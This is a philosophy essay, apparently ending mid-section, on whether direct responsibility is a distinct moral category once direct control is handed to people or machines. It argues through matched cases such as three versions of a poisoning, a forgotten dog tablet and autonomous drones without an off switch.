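# Direct responsibility and the loss of direct control

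## Responsibility, blame, and direct and indirect control

In moral philosophy, people are responsible for something when it would be fitting to praise or blame them for it. Most philosophers think people are responsible only for what they could control. Control can be direct or indirect. Someone pouring tea controls her hand directly and the level of the tea indirectly, through her hand and the pot. If she asks a colleague to pour, her control over the tea is even less direct. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility can also be direct or indirect. "Direct responsibility" might be a distinct kind of responsibility with its own weight, or the phrase might only describe how a person was connected to what happened.

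Suppose Ruth has agreed to look after her neighbour's dog for a week, and the dog needs a heart tablet every morning. On Thursday she is busy and asks her teenage son to give the tablet. He forgets, and by evening the dog is at the vet's. If Ruth had forgotten the tablet herself, the neighbour could obviously have blamed her. Is she less to blame because her son forgot it? Would anything change if she had left the tablet in a timed feeder, and the feeder had jammed? Ruth could plausibly say in her defence that she didn't forget anything, but the neighbour could plausibly reply that giving the tablet was her job.

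### What "responsible" can mean

Ruth's case is difficult partly because "responsibility" can mean several things, and she may be responsible in some senses but not in others.

Causal responsibility is the most minimal kind of responsibility. A toddler who knocks over a candle and starts a fire is causally responsible for it but is not an appropriate target of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but that doesn't settle whether anyone may blame him for it.

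Accountability and liability are closer to blame, though neither requires as much control. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, illustrate this with a person who suddenly slaps someone during a conversation. The victim may fairly demand an explanation, because the slapper is accountable, meaning obliged to account for what happened or for their part in it. If the cause was a seizure, blame would be inappropriate, but the demand was still fair because the victim had reason to suspect that the slapper was in control. If the slap also did real damage, the slapper, after regaining control, ought to help and perhaps call a doctor. This obligation to put a harm right is liability. Some philosophers, including H. L. A. Hart, hold that people are morally liable only for what they are to blame for. Others, such as Tony Honoré, think that having caused the harm is sometimes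 enough.

Forward-looking responsibility is more like a job, an obligation to see to it that something happens in the future. Ruth took on this kind of responsibility when she agreed to mind the dog, which is why "it was her job" has some force. But having that responsibility does not settle whether she is to blame because, as van de Poel and Sand note, people can do everything such a responsibility demands and the outcome may still be bad.

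The dispute about direct responsibility concerns blameworthiness. A blameworthy person is a fitting target of blame, whether or not anyone actually blames them. Ruth's neighbour may be too polite to say a word, or may have good reasons to let the matter drop, and Ruth could be blameworthy all the same. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Gary Watson uses "accountability" for being open to moral demands and to adverse treatment for failing them, which is much nearer to blameworthiness. Here it keeps the narrower meaning of owing an explanation.)

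A fitting response is also different from a useful one. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking whom to punish or reward to get the intended effect, and J. J. C. Smart later defended a similar view. On that approach, directness could matter for purely practical reasons. Scolding the boy who forgot might do more good than scolding the mother who asked him, or less good if she will be choosing a helper again next week. R. Jay Wallace objects that the approach does not stay focused on the person who did wrong, because it includes anyone the response might influence. In exceptional cases, it could even justify treating someone known to be innocent as blameworthy. Whether Ruth deserves blame depends on Ruth and what she did, not on the good that blaming her might do.

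### The control condition and the knowledge condition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists accept two conditions on responsibility. Applied to blame, the control condition is that people are blameworthy only for what was in some sense under their control. The knowledge condition, which philosophers usually call the epistemic condition, requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what the act was or might lead to.

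Philosophers often state the control condition more broadly. Dana Nelkin's standard formulation applies it to all moral assessment. Van de Poel and Sand restrict it to blame, because they think control plays little or no part in some moral assessments (one can find a man callous without supposing that he chose to be). A minority of philosophers, called attributionists, reject the condition even for blame. They include George Sher and Angela Smith, and they hold that people can be to blame for things outside their control if those things reflect, for example, their judgements about what matters. If they are right, the difference between direct and indirect control matters much less to the theory of blame, since blame would require neither.

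The knowledge condition has several parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John blamelessly mistook the button for a light switch, he has an excuse. To be blameworthy, he would plausibly need to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong and what might follow. Some philosophers add that he would need to believe he could have done something else.

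Awareness of consequences is the part that bears most on delegation, and philosophers disagree about how specific it must be. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think the agent must believe that the specific kind of event that occurred could result, for example that Mary might break her arm. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think a more general belief is enough, such as that someone might get hurt. Many writers also require only that the outcome was reasonably foreseeable, not that the agent actually foresaw it. Which view is right matters a lot for people who delegate, since they seldom foresee exactly how things will go wrong. Ruth knew that a missed tablet could harm the dog, which may be all the general view requires. On the specific view, more depends on whether it occurred to her that her son might forget.

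Strictly speaking, the condition does not require knowledge. Gideon Rosen describes a would-be poisoner, Dorfman, who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar in its place. This time the arsenic is real. Dorfman has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he does not *know* that he is poisoning his wife, but he correctly believes that he is, and that seems enough for blame.

### Guidance control

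On a natural view, blame requires enough control that the person could have done something else. The most influential alternative comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, chiefly in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, distinguishes two kinds of control using the example of a driver who wants to turn right and steers a working car that way. The driver has guidance control insofar as he actually guides the car. He could also have steered left, and Fischer calls this further power regulative control. The two usually occur together, but Fischer and Ravizza claim that blame requires only guidance control.

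Guidance control of an action has two requirements. The action must come from a psychological process that responds to reasons, and the process must be the agent's own. Someone acting under hypnosis or a truly irresistible urge fails the first requirement, because they would act the same way whatever reasons there were. The process need not respond perfectly to reasons, since people often ignore good reasons and are still to blame for what they do. Fischer and Ravizza require an intelligible pattern, in which an agent who would accept one reason as sufficient would also accept a stronger one, and at least some of the reasons the agent recognizes are moral.

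The case for dropping the power to do otherwise as a requirement for responsibility rests on a type of example that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) gives a version called "Assassin", in which Sam has decided for his own reasons to murder the mayor. His friend Jack approves but worries that Sam might waver, so Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that will force him to decide on the murder and carry it out if he shows any sign of backing out. Sam never wavers and shoots the mayor as planned, so the device stays idle. Sam could not have done otherwise because of the device, but he seems as guilty as any assassin, since it had no influence on what he did. Fischer has a matching case for praise, in which Matthew deserves credit for diving in to save a drowning child without a second thought, even though irresistible guilt would have driven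 him into the water if he had considered walking on.

Carl Ginet and David Widerker have pressed a dilemma against Frankfurt's original example, and it also applies to Jack. The dilemma concerns how Jack can be sure what Sam will do. If earlier events causally settle Sam's choice, anyone who thinks responsibility is incompatible with determinism will deny that Sam is responsible. If nothing settles it, perhaps Sam could have done otherwise. Defenders have answered with more elaborate cases, and the dispute continues. It belongs mainly to the debate about free will. Delegation raises a different problem, namely how much control a person has once they have acted and the outcome depends on other things.

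Van de Poel and Sand explain that Fischer and Ravizza divide the path to an outcome into two parts. The first runs from the agent's own reasons-responsive process to a bodily movement, and must meet the condition for actions. The second runs from the movement to the outcome, and must be sensitive to the movement. To check this sensitivity, we hold the actual type of process fixed, leave out any triggering event that did not occur, and ask whether a different movement would have led to a different outcome. In "Assassin", the device never intervened, so we leave out its intervention. If Sam's finger had stayed still under those conditions, the mayor would have lived. Sam therefore has guidance control over the mayor's death, even though he could not have prevented it.

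In "Missile", another example from Fischer and Ravizza, Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan can deflect it to a less populous part of the city, but she is too close to keep it from hitting the city. She deflects it. Joan may well be responsible for the fact that one district was hit rather than another, but she is not responsible for the fact that Washington was hit. Sam could not prevent the outcome in his case either, so Joan's inability to prevent it cannot be what excuses her. The difference is that in her case the actual process, a missile already in flight, leads to the city being hit however she moves.

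Omissions follow a similar pattern, and they matter because delegators often go wrong by failing to check. In Fischer's "Sloth", John sees a child struggling in the sea and cannot be bothered to help. He does not know that the child would have drowned a second later whatever he did. John may be to blame for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save it. By the same reasoning, if Ruth never rang home on Thursday and the line was dead all day, she might be to blame for not trying to check, but not for failing to find out.

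Fischer and Ravizza's account of control over outcomes has a known weakness. Gunnar Björnsson describes three people who each pour a substance into a lake, unaware of one another. Two doses are enough to poison it. The lake would still have been poisoned if any one of the three had held back, so on Fischer and Ravizza's criterion none of them controls the outcome and none is responsible, which seems plainly wrong. Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker condition, that the agent's act must make a difference in at least one possible scenario. Each polluter meets this condition, because each dose would be decisive if only one other person had poured. They concede that the condition may be too weak and that nobody has found quite the right formulation. They still think that sensitivity of outcomes to actions is the right kind of condition, and the lake example gives no reason to doubt this.

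Fischer and Ravizza set no limit on the length of the second stretch. It may include a trigger and a bullet, or a fuse that burns for an hour. Whether it can include another person's free choice is a harder question.

### Direct and indirect control

The literature on free will often refers to direct control, but Mele (2016) observes in *Direct control* that nothing close to a full account of it exists. He proposes, as a minimum requirement, that someone who exercises direct control over a thing does not control it *only* by controlling something else. Indirect control is control by way of something else, such as an earlier choice, a device or another person.

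Mele illustrates indirect control with Joe, who ties a rope round a log and drags it to a woodpile. Joe controls the log indirectly, by controlling the rope, and he controls the rope indirectly, by moving his body. In a simpler case, which Mele takes from John Bishop, a person presses a button to make a light flash. The person has direct control over pressing the button and indirect control over the light.

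Direct control extends perhaps to the movements of one's limbs, or to what philosophers call basic actions, which a person performs without having to do something else as a means. Mental acts count as well. On the views Mele considers, someone who decides to buy a house exercises direct control either over the deciding or over coming to have the intention. Long before the decision, the person exercises *indirect* control over what it will be, by visiting houses and questioning agents.

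On any of these answers, people have direct control over very little, and almost everything they get blamed for is outside their direct control. Sam controls the mayor's death indirectly, through a gun. If he had hired a gunman, his control would still have been indirect, through both the gunman and the gun. So the distinction between direct and indirect control is different from the distinction between doing something oneself and getting it done, although people confuse the two in everyday talk of being "directly responsible". Delegation is one of several kinds of indirect control, in which someone hands a task, and moment-to-moment control over carrying it out, to another person or a system.

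Direct control is not enough for blame, either. Mele points out that very young children act intentionally, and so presumably exercise direct control over something, before they can act freely.

### Control without controlling

In *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), Ezio Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio distinguish control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is an activity. A person can have either without the other. When people say that a task is out of their hands, they usually mean that they have stopped doing something, and Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that this tells us little about whether they are still in control.

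Their example of controlling without control is a security guard who watches the entrance to a bank all night and learns in the morning that robbers got in from underneath. She was controlling the whole time. They allow that intuitions may differ, and one could say that she did control the entrance. But she had no control over whether anyone robbed the bank, which she was there to prevent.

Control without controlling is more common. An adult who knows how to walk has control over her steps without doing anything extra to control them. Gilbert Ryle, whom the paper quotes, contrasted this with a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who has to think about every step. Tennis players stop looking at the racket as they improve. In such cases, people pay less attention because they have become better at the task.

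Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio extend the point from habits to machines. The lights in their office corridor go on automatically when someone walks in. The members of the department have outsourced switching and monitoring the lights without losing control of them. They may even have gained some control, because the system guards against laziness and forgetfulness and so saves energy. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish the claim that outsourcing an activity can increase control from the weaker claim that it need not reduce it. Only the weaker claim is needed to show that handing over the activity is not, as such, a loss of control.

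They use "direct control" to mean conscious, attentive control of a performance, so they count acting from habit as giving up some of that control. In Mele's sense, a person walking by habit can still directly control her legs. From here on, the term has Mele's meaning.

Everything in the corridor example depends on a proviso, that people keep overall control of the system to which they have handed the activity. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio locate this in a reversible decision. The department voted for automatic lights and could vote them out again. If university administrators had imposed the lights and the department had no say, its members could not claim to control them, however well the system suited their purposes. Must there also be an off switch? For corridor lights the authors think not, since a visitor with a sensible objection would rightly expect the department to raise it at the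 next meeting and not to plead that the matter was out of its hands. For autonomous military drones they think the answer changes. A political leader who approved the drones but has no way to shut them down no longer controls them, and may still be responsible for what they do. (Theories of derivative responsibility, which trace blame back to an earlier choice, try to explain how that can be.)

### The control paradox and three kinds of loss

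Di Nucci's later book *The Control Paradox* (2020) is about this pattern. It starts from the observation that people often bring in new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that the machines are taking control away from them. Di Nucci states the paradox as "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". He argues that software is better than people at controlling a car, so anyone who cares about safe traffic should let software do the driving. He finds the same structure in politics, where voters hand power to representatives to govern themselves better and then feel that they have lost that power.

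The apparent paradox largely disappears once control of a task is distinguished from control of its result. People give up control of a task, such as steering, in order to control its result better, such as arriving unhurt. Whether this works in a given case is a factual question, and the earlier paper gives some reasons for caution. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio mention that people sometimes delegate because of commercial pressure rather than because the other party is better at the job. They also say that direct conscious control is preferable when the routine that takes over may conflict with a person's wider goals, or when outsiders might seize control of that routine.

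"Losing control" of a delegated task can mean that a person no longer carries it out, no longer watches it, or can no longer stop or reverse it. In practice, these do not always occur together.

Van de Poel and Sand describe the director of a bus company who is responsible for getting passengers safely from one place to another. She drives no buses, but she might see to it that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and has them inspected. They draw on Robert Goodin's account, in which seeing to something means making sure that a process is in place to bring it about, checking from time to time that the process still works, and changing or replacing it if it doesn't. The director can do all of this from an office. She has delegated the task but kept the oversight and the power to step in. Van de Poel and Sand require that she be able to secure the result in normal circumstances,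 but not that she be able to prevent every accident, such as one caused by a storm or a terrorist attack.

The members of Di Nucci's department have given up more, since they neither switch the lights nor supervise the switching, but they can still undo the arrangement. An officer who could watch everything a drone did on a screen, but had no means of recalling or stopping it, would be in the opposite position. As the security guard case illustrates, watching is worth little without the power to affect what matters.

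Ruth gave up carrying out the task herself. If she was at a desk all Thursday with a phone beside her, she could have checked on her son and made sure the dog got the tablet by mid-morning. If she was on a long flight, she could do neither once the plane took off. "It was out of my hands" is true in both versions, but it is a much weaker excuse in the first, where she could have put things right and did not. In the second, the obvious next question is whether she should have left the dog with a fifteen-year-old and no back-up. Neither point depends on the mere fact that her son, rather than Ruth, was meant to give the tablet.

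### A test for directness

A normative category is a classification that by itself changes whether people may blame someone, for what or how much, or what that person owes. On nearly every view, it makes this kind of difference whether someone harmed another person knowingly or in blameless ignorance. Which hand they used might matter a great deal to a detective, but it does not by itself change their blame or what they owe.

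The words "by itself" are the most important in that definition because direct and indirect cases tend to differ in other ways too. People who act through others usually know less about the situation, are less certain of the result and have less chance to intervene. If Ruth deserves less blame for her son's lapse than she would for her own, the reason may be that she had good grounds for trusting him. That would be a difference in care and foresight, and it would not show whether directness made any difference. A fair comparison therefore needs two cases that differ only in the route from agent to harm. They should match in what the agent knew and intended, how much care she took, how likely the harm was, what power she had to prevent it and what harm occurred. Real cases rarely match this closely, which is one reason philosophers use invented ones.

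Blame can also differ in scope, which is the number of things a person is to blame for, and in degree, which is how much blame the person deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman uses his distinction to say that when a wrong decision has the bad consequences the agent foresaw, she is to blame for more things but is no more blameworthy than if they had never come about. Not everyone accepts the distinction. Using it, though, one could say that if Ruth knew her son was forgetful, she is to blame both for relying on him and for the dog's illness, without having to say that being to blame for two things makes her twice as blameworthy. A difference in scope or degree would be enough to make directness a normative category, provided nothing else explained the difference. The test for each argument and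 case below is therefore whether directness by itself changes the scope or degree of blame.

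## The argument that responsibility has no direct and indirect forms

Since control can be direct or indirect, one might expect responsibility to divide in the same way. A short argument suggests that it does not:

1. Direct and indirect control differ in the connection between an agent and an outcome.
2. Responsibility has parallel forms only if that difference changes the blame an agent deserves.
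3. When agents match in knowledge, intention and the risk they take, the difference does not change the blame.

If these premises are true, direct responsibility is not a normative category. The phrase would still describe how a person's conduct led to a harm, but not what the person deserves.

The argument is a reconstruction that builds on Di Nucci's work on control, but he does not necessarily endorse its premises or conclusion. He makes a related claim in *The Control Paradox*. According to Porter's (2021) University of York doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Di Nucci holds that if people can still intervene in a machine's work, their responsibility does not depend on whether they also guide it. That distinction, between being able to intervene and actually guiding the machine, is different from the one between direct and indirect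 control.

Porter's own view is closer to the argument. She thinks that losing direct control is not in itself a problem for holding people responsible, because indirect control can ground responsibility too. For example, people who control a system only through a fail-safe mechanism can still be responsible for what it does when it relies on that mechanism. But her view is too weak to support the argument, because someone could accept it and still think that people with only indirect control deserve less blame.

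### The premises

The premise about control follows from the definitions. If we hear that someone controls a light indirectly, through a button, we learn what stands between her and the light, but not whether she knew the light would flash, whether she wanted it to, or how reliable the wiring was.

The second premise needs more defence, because people can sort cases of responsibility however they like. Ruth's son forgot the dog's tablet on a Thursday, and an insurer might find it useful to sort claims by weekday, but nobody would infer that each weekday has its own form of responsibility. A distinction marks out forms of responsibility only if it affects what is at stake in calling someone responsible, which here is blame.

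A critic could reply that this standard is too strict, since a distinction may explain why someone is to blame without changing how much. Suppose two people each owe a neighbour fifty pounds, one because he borrowed it and the other because he broke her window. It is useful to know how each debt arose, but they owe the same amount, and the borrower could not pay less on the ground that his was a different form of debt.

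The same is true of direct responsibility in its usual philosophical sense, responsibility that does not depend on responsibility for anything earlier. Philosophers who trace blame back to an earlier choice use this notion to explain how people can be to blame for things they could no longer control. They can accept the argument and keep the notion, and need only give up the idea that people deserve more blame, or blame for more things, because their responsibility is direct.

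The argument also applies only to blame. *A Logic of Delegation*, by the computer scientists Norman and Reed, starts from "direct agent responsibility" to describe how agents acquire, transfer and discharge responsibility. These terms suit responsibility for a task. When Ruth asked her son to give the dog its tablet, he acquired a task, and it made a practical difference that he, not Ruth, now had to find the tablets. He could discharge that responsibility by giving the dog its tablet. However, giving the dog a tablet on Friday would not remove either person's blame for what happened on Thursday.

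### Three poisonings

Opponents are most likely to reject the third premise, which matched cases can test. Agnes stands to inherit from her uncle Walter, who drinks a glass of sherry at six every evening. At noon one day she sets out to kill him. In one version, she pours poison into his decanter. In another, she loads the poison into a dispenser above the decanter, with a timer set to release it just before six. In the last, she gives a poisoned bottle to a courier, who believes it is a birthday present and delivers it just before six. In every version, Walter drinks the sherry and dies.

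The versions need to match closely. In all of them, Agnes wants Walter dead and knows that the dose is fatal. Each plan has a nine in ten chance of working, and she knows this. Until six o'clock, she could save him with a phone call. The delay also has to be the same, so she poisons the decanter at noon, not as he reaches for his glass. Someone who sets a timer has hours to change her mind, and we might blame her more for letting them pass. If Agnes had no such hours when she poisoned the decanter by hand, we could easily mistake the effect of the delay for an effect of the timer.

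If we hold all this fixed, Agnes murders Walter in each version and seems equally to blame for his death. She could not lessen her blame, or what she owes his widow, by saying that the dispenser released the poison or that she only handed over a parcel.

The courier version widens the scope of Agnes's blame, because she has also tricked an innocent man into carrying poison, and he will have to live with having delivered it. This extra blame comes from wronging the courier. The timer also comes between Agnes and the death, but it adds no such blame. If she had poisoned the decanter by hand and played an equally cruel trick on a courier that afternoon, she would be to blame for the trick as well.

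Porter suggests that being harmed by a machine may in itself be morally and psychologically damaging. If so, a victim who knew about the timed dispenser would suffer a somewhat different harm, and the cases would no longer match. But Walter never finds out how the poison got into his sherry, so this cannot affect the comparison.

Perhaps it often takes more callousness to pour poison than to set a timer. A poisoner who chose the timer because she could not bear to pour the poison herself might be less callous than one who could, which would count in her favour on views that tie blame to what an act reveals about a person. But we can remove this difference in attitude by supposing that Agnes is indifferent among the three methods and uses the dispenser only because she already owns one.

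### Where direct control ends

Agnes lacks direct control over Walter's death even when she pours the poison herself, just as Sam lacked direct control over the mayor's death. So all three poisonings involve indirect control, and the comparison is between shorter and longer routes to a death. Someone who believes in direct responsibility could say that this is why the blame was equal.

If people are directly responsible only for what they directly control, then no poisoner is directly responsible for a death, and neither is a man who stabs someone. The category would no longer separate people who do things themselves from people who delegate, so delegators could not use it to claim less responsibility. To separate the two groups, the opponent has to extend direct responsibility to some effects outside the body.

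One well-motivated place to draw it is between using a tool and delegating. Porter quotes Di Nucci's remark that the recipients of a delegated task act on our behalf or in our place, which he illustrates with the difference between cooking, with all the implements it takes, and having someone cook for you. She notes that even a bike lock might seem to replace the hand that would otherwise hold the bike. To exclude such devices, she counts a machine as taking a person's place only if it takes over a task for which a human would have to make decisions. By that standard, the timer is a tool. The courier is a person to whom Agnes has handed a delivery, so the line falls between him and the timer. Yet Agnes is no less to blame for the death when she uses the courier than when she uses the timer. (The philosopher Blomberg goes further and argues that people can be responsible for another person's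 free and intentional act in relevantly the same way as for things they do by doing something else. The courier raises no such difficulty, since he does not choose to poison anyone.)

Fischer and Ravizza's theory gives some independent support to this verdict. They distinguish an outcome, such as the mayor being killed, from an outcome brought about in a specific way, such as the mayor being killed by me. As van de Poel and Sand report, they hold that an agent has guidance control over an outcome of the specific kind if she has guidance control over some act and it is reasonable to expect her to believe that the outcome will or may result from it. Agnes controls the pouring, the setting of the timer and the handing over of the bottle, and she expects Walter to die each time. The condition does not depend on how many steps lie between the act and the death. But it only concerns whether an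 agent has control at all, so our only basis for saying that the *degree* of blame is the same is our judgement about the cases.

All three cases are murders, which might also matter. Agnes is so obviously wicked that her malice could hide a small effect of directness, so consider a milder example. Tom has invited a guest who he knows is allergic to nuts, and he does not bother to read the label on a new bottle of oil. In one version he dresses the salad himself, in another he fills a machine that dresses it, and in a third he asks his daughter to use the oil on the counter. The oil contains walnut, and the guest spends the night in hospital. Tom's fault in each version is that he did not read the label. He had the same reason and the same chance to read it, and he seems equally to blame in all three.

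None of this proves the third premise, which covers every case. Something that makes no difference in one setting may make a difference in another, and a single well-matched pair of cases in which the blame differed would refute the premise.

### What delegation takes away

The claim that direct responsibility is absent where direct control is lost can be read in two ways, with very different consequences for a person who delegates. On the first reading, direct responsibility is real but needs direct control, so delegating ends it. On the second, direct responsibility never existed as a normative category, so there was nothing for delegation to end.

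If direct responsibility is real and needs direct control, delegators lose direct responsibility when they hand over the task. On the view that people are responsible only for what they directly control, they then have no responsibility for the result. On a more moderate view, they keep an indirect responsibility. If indirect responsibility makes them less blameworthy, people can reduce their blame just by having someone or something else carry out the last step, even if they know exactly what will happen. Agnes could reduce hers by buying a timer, and because a timer cannot be to blame for anything, the share she loses would not pass to anyone else. An ordinary premeditated murder would then involve a small responsibility gap, which is hard to believe.

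If there was never any such thing as direct responsibility, it is true but uninformative to say that none remains once direct control is lost. Similarly, it may be true that no witches were left in a village after its bridge collapsed, but if there were never any witches, we learn nothing from this about the effects of the collapse. On this view, delegation does not reduce people's responsibility just by making their control less direct. They still have to answer for the decision to delegate, for the choice of helper or machine, and for whatever they should have foreseen and prevented.

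It does not follow that they are to blame for everything that happens afterwards. Porter points out that someone who organises a cricket match is surely not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. Delegating can also change how much a person is to blame, because it often changes what they know and what they can still do. If Ruth was on a long flight, her excuse for not checking on her son is that she could not have checked. She would have an equally good excuse if she had planned to give him the tablet herself and her train had broken down in a tunnel.

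"I wasn't directly responsible" can also be a plain statement of fact. Ruth might say it to tell the neighbour that it was her son's job to give the tablet that morning. This helps anyone who wants to find out what went wrong or stop it happening again. The statement becomes an excuse only if she expects the neighbour to blame her less because of it. One way to tell which she means is to ask whether she would accept the same words from Agnes.

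### The leader who cannot stop the drones

The political leader who approved autonomous drones without an off switch has lost all control of them, not just direct control, yet she may still be responsible for what they do. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio explain that people can be responsible for events beyond their control if some other condition holds, for example that they had some control over earlier things that could reasonably have been expected to lead to those events. The leader controlled the approval, and she could reasonably have expected armed drones to kill people.

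Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio add that people can control something without being responsible for it, if "responsible" means culpable, because what they do is sometimes justified. A leader with a working off switch might have full control over a justified strike and deserve no blame for it.

The example shows that someone can still be to blame after losing control, but it does not settle whether directness matters. Someone who believes in direct responsibility can say that the leader is directly responsible for the approval and only indirectly responsible for the deaths. To test that, suppose a second leader has no autonomous drones and orders every strike herself, expecting her orders to kill about fifty bystanders over the year. The leader who approved the drones had the same military aim and equally good evidence that they would kill about fifty bystanders. Both forecasts turn out to be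 correct.

If one leader's aim did not justify fifty deaths, neither did the other's. It is hard to see why the leader who approved the drones should be less to blame for the deaths. She may even have more to answer for, because she could have insisted on a way to stop the drones and did not, which would make her to blame for the loss of control as well. If instead there was a switch and saboteurs destroyed it in a way nobody could have foreseen, she has an excuse for any deaths she would have used the switch to prevent. Her control over the drones is indirect in both versions, so indirectness cannot be what excuses her in the second.

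In *Are drones out of control?*, Di Nucci (2016) argues that people distrust drones partly because they are biased in favour of direct, conscious control. He goes further than the earlier paper and claims that delegating control to a person or a system normally increases it. The leader without a switch is an exception to this claim.

Di Nucci worries that drones make killing politically easier, and he does not defend the way governments have used them. He cites President Obama's warning in a 2013 speech that manned operations could make the United States look like an occupying army and might trigger a major international crisis. Drones avoid much of that risk. The US government says its strikes between 2009 and 2015, some of them by manned aircraft, killed between 2,372 and 2,581 enemy combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. Other estimates put the civilian deaths as high as 800. Di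 Nucci thinks we can safely assume that many of these people would have lived if the United States had not had armed drones.

If he is right, a leader's decision to use drones may greatly change what she is to blame for. She may authorize killings that she would never have authorized if she had needed to send soldiers. But the difference lies in how many people die and whether their deaths are justified. A manned aircraft that carried as little political risk would raise the same concern.

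### Weaker control

People who act through others often have less control over the result. For example, a chauffeur may take a wrong turn, and the passenger may notice too late to correct it. It seems right to blame people less for things they had little power to affect, so people with indirect control often deserve less blame. This would count against the argument only if they deserved less blame because their control was indirect, rather than because it was weak.

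Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, distinguishes how direct control is from how strong it is. Turning the steering wheel yourself is a more direct form of control than telling a chauffeur where to go. Control is more *robust* if it holds up in a wider range of circumstances, as when a skilled driver can manage a car in bad weather or when tired. Nyholm lists other aspects of control, including whether the thing controlled follows one's wishes or instructions, how well one understands it, and whether one can monitor it, intervene, or change or stop it. Control can be very direct but otherwise weak. A learner driving on an icy road steers the car directly but has little control over where it goes. She would have more if she sat in the back seat and an experienced driver followed her instructions.

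Adding steps does not always weaken control either. Suppose a shopkeeper remembers to lock up by hand seven nights in ten. He then fits an electric lock that works nineteen times in twenty and gives the job of locking up to an assistant who remembers nineteen nights in twenty. If the assistant and the lock fail independently, the shop is secure about nine nights in ten (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90), so the shopkeeper has better control over the result even though there are more steps between him and it.

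Di Nucci's own example is his bicycle, which he has locked in the courtyard. The lock guards it better than he could by standing over it, and he can work in the meantime. He compares this with what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls choosing not to choose, where people let someone with better information decide for them and are often better off. Di Nucci may be wrong that delegation *normally* increases control, but indirect control is sometimes stronger than direct control, and that is enough to answer this objection.

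We can then separate directness from strength to see which affects blame. Suppose Agnes's hands shake so badly that pouring the poison herself would have only a one in ten chance of working. Using the courier still has a nine in ten chance, so she chooses him. Her control over Walter's death is now less direct but much stronger. Nobody would think that choosing a more reliable way to kill Walter made her less blameworthy.

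Porter describes harms that arise when an autonomous system behaves in a way that nobody anticipated and leaves people too little time to step in. She distinguishes a literal capacity to intervene from a practical one that the person could actually use, and she thinks Di Nucci is wrong to rest people's responsibility on the literal capacity alone. So she accepts that people sometimes lose control over what a machine does, but she says that this is "not because direct control is lost". Direct control is always missing when an autonomous system is at work, even when people could easily have stopped it.

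### Less knowledge

People who delegate also tend to know less about what is going on. Porter quotes Hakli and Mäkelä, who argue that people who let robots and algorithms decide for them give up knowledge of what those decisions will be, and that even the programmers are often surprised. Someone who could not have known about a harm has a good excuse, so if indirect agents usually know less, they will usually be less to blame.

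The courier case separates knowledge from directness. The courier is much closer to Walter's death than Agnes is, since he carries the bottle to the house and hands it over. But he has no reason to suspect anything, and he is not to blame at all. Agnes may be fifty miles away, but she knows everything and is fully to blame. If closeness to a harm mattered by itself, the courier would deserve some blame.

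The person further away sometimes knows more about the danger. A regional manager who receives accident reports from twenty warehouses may know more about a faulty type of ladder than anyone who climbs one. If she does nothing and a worker falls, the foreman who sent the worker up may not have known the ladder was dangerous.

Ignorance also has to be blameless to excuse someone. As Porter notes, people cannot plead ignorance that is due to their own negligence. If Ruth's son had also forgotten the tablet on Tuesday and Wednesday, and Ruth had never asked him about it, she could hardly defend herself by saying she had no idea he was unreliable.

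A difference in knowledge, rather than in directness, may explain why the political leader who orders every strike seems worse than the one who approved the drones. The first might know that a particular family lives next to the target, while the second knows only that about fifty bystanders will die somewhere, and perhaps it is worse to kill people one can identify. We can remove this difference by supposing that the first leader chooses from a list of coded locations, with the same forecast of fifty deaths and no information about who lives where. Her orders still lead to the strikes more directly than the other leader's approval does, but we no longer have that reason to think her worse.

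Whether people are excused by indirectness or by blameless ignorance matters, even if knowledge and directness always go together in practice. Porter does think that people who hand decisions to an autonomous system necessarily give up some first-hand knowledge of what it does. But if indirectness excused people, the regional manager would have the same excuse whether she had read every accident report or none of them. If blameless ignorance is what excuses people, she has no excuse if she read the reports and a poor one if she left them unopened.

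Directness is still useful as evidence. The police would be sensible to start with the courier, because people who hand over a bottle usually know more about its contents than strangers do. He owes the police an explanation, as the man with the seizure owed one to the person he slapped. Once he has shown that he knew nothing about the poison, the fact that he carried the bottle is no reason to blame him.

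### Doing harm and enabling it

Many people think that doing harm is worse than enabling or allowing it. If delegators merely enable harms that others do, they might deserve less blame even when they know just as much and have just as much control. This objection is more serious than an appeal to weak control or ignorance, because the difference would remain in cases matched for knowledge and control.

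The difference between doing and allowing does not apply to every case of delegation, however. If Ruth had forgotten the tablet herself, she would have allowed the dog to become ill. When her son forgot, the dog became ill because nobody treated it. Ruth does nothing harmful in either case, so the difference gives us no reason to judge the two cases differently.

In other cases, people do harm by an indirect route. When Agnes sets the timer, she kills Walter. It would be odd to say that she only enables the dispenser to kill him, and almost as odd to say this about the courier. People can also enable harm by quite a short route. Suppose gas is leaking into Walter's bedroom through no fault of Agnes's, and she switches off the alarm that would have woken him. She enables his death with her own hand, but she does not start the process that kills him.

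The same is true of allowing harm. *Agency without Action* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2024) discusses witting omissions, in which people decide not to interfere while fully or almost fully aware of what they are doing. They either intend the harm or at least know that it is likely. In an unwitting omission, the person would have acted differently had they known better. Suppose Agnes is standing next to Walter when he picks up a bottle of weedkiller by mistake and pours himself a glass. She could save him with one word, but she keeps quiet because she wants the money.

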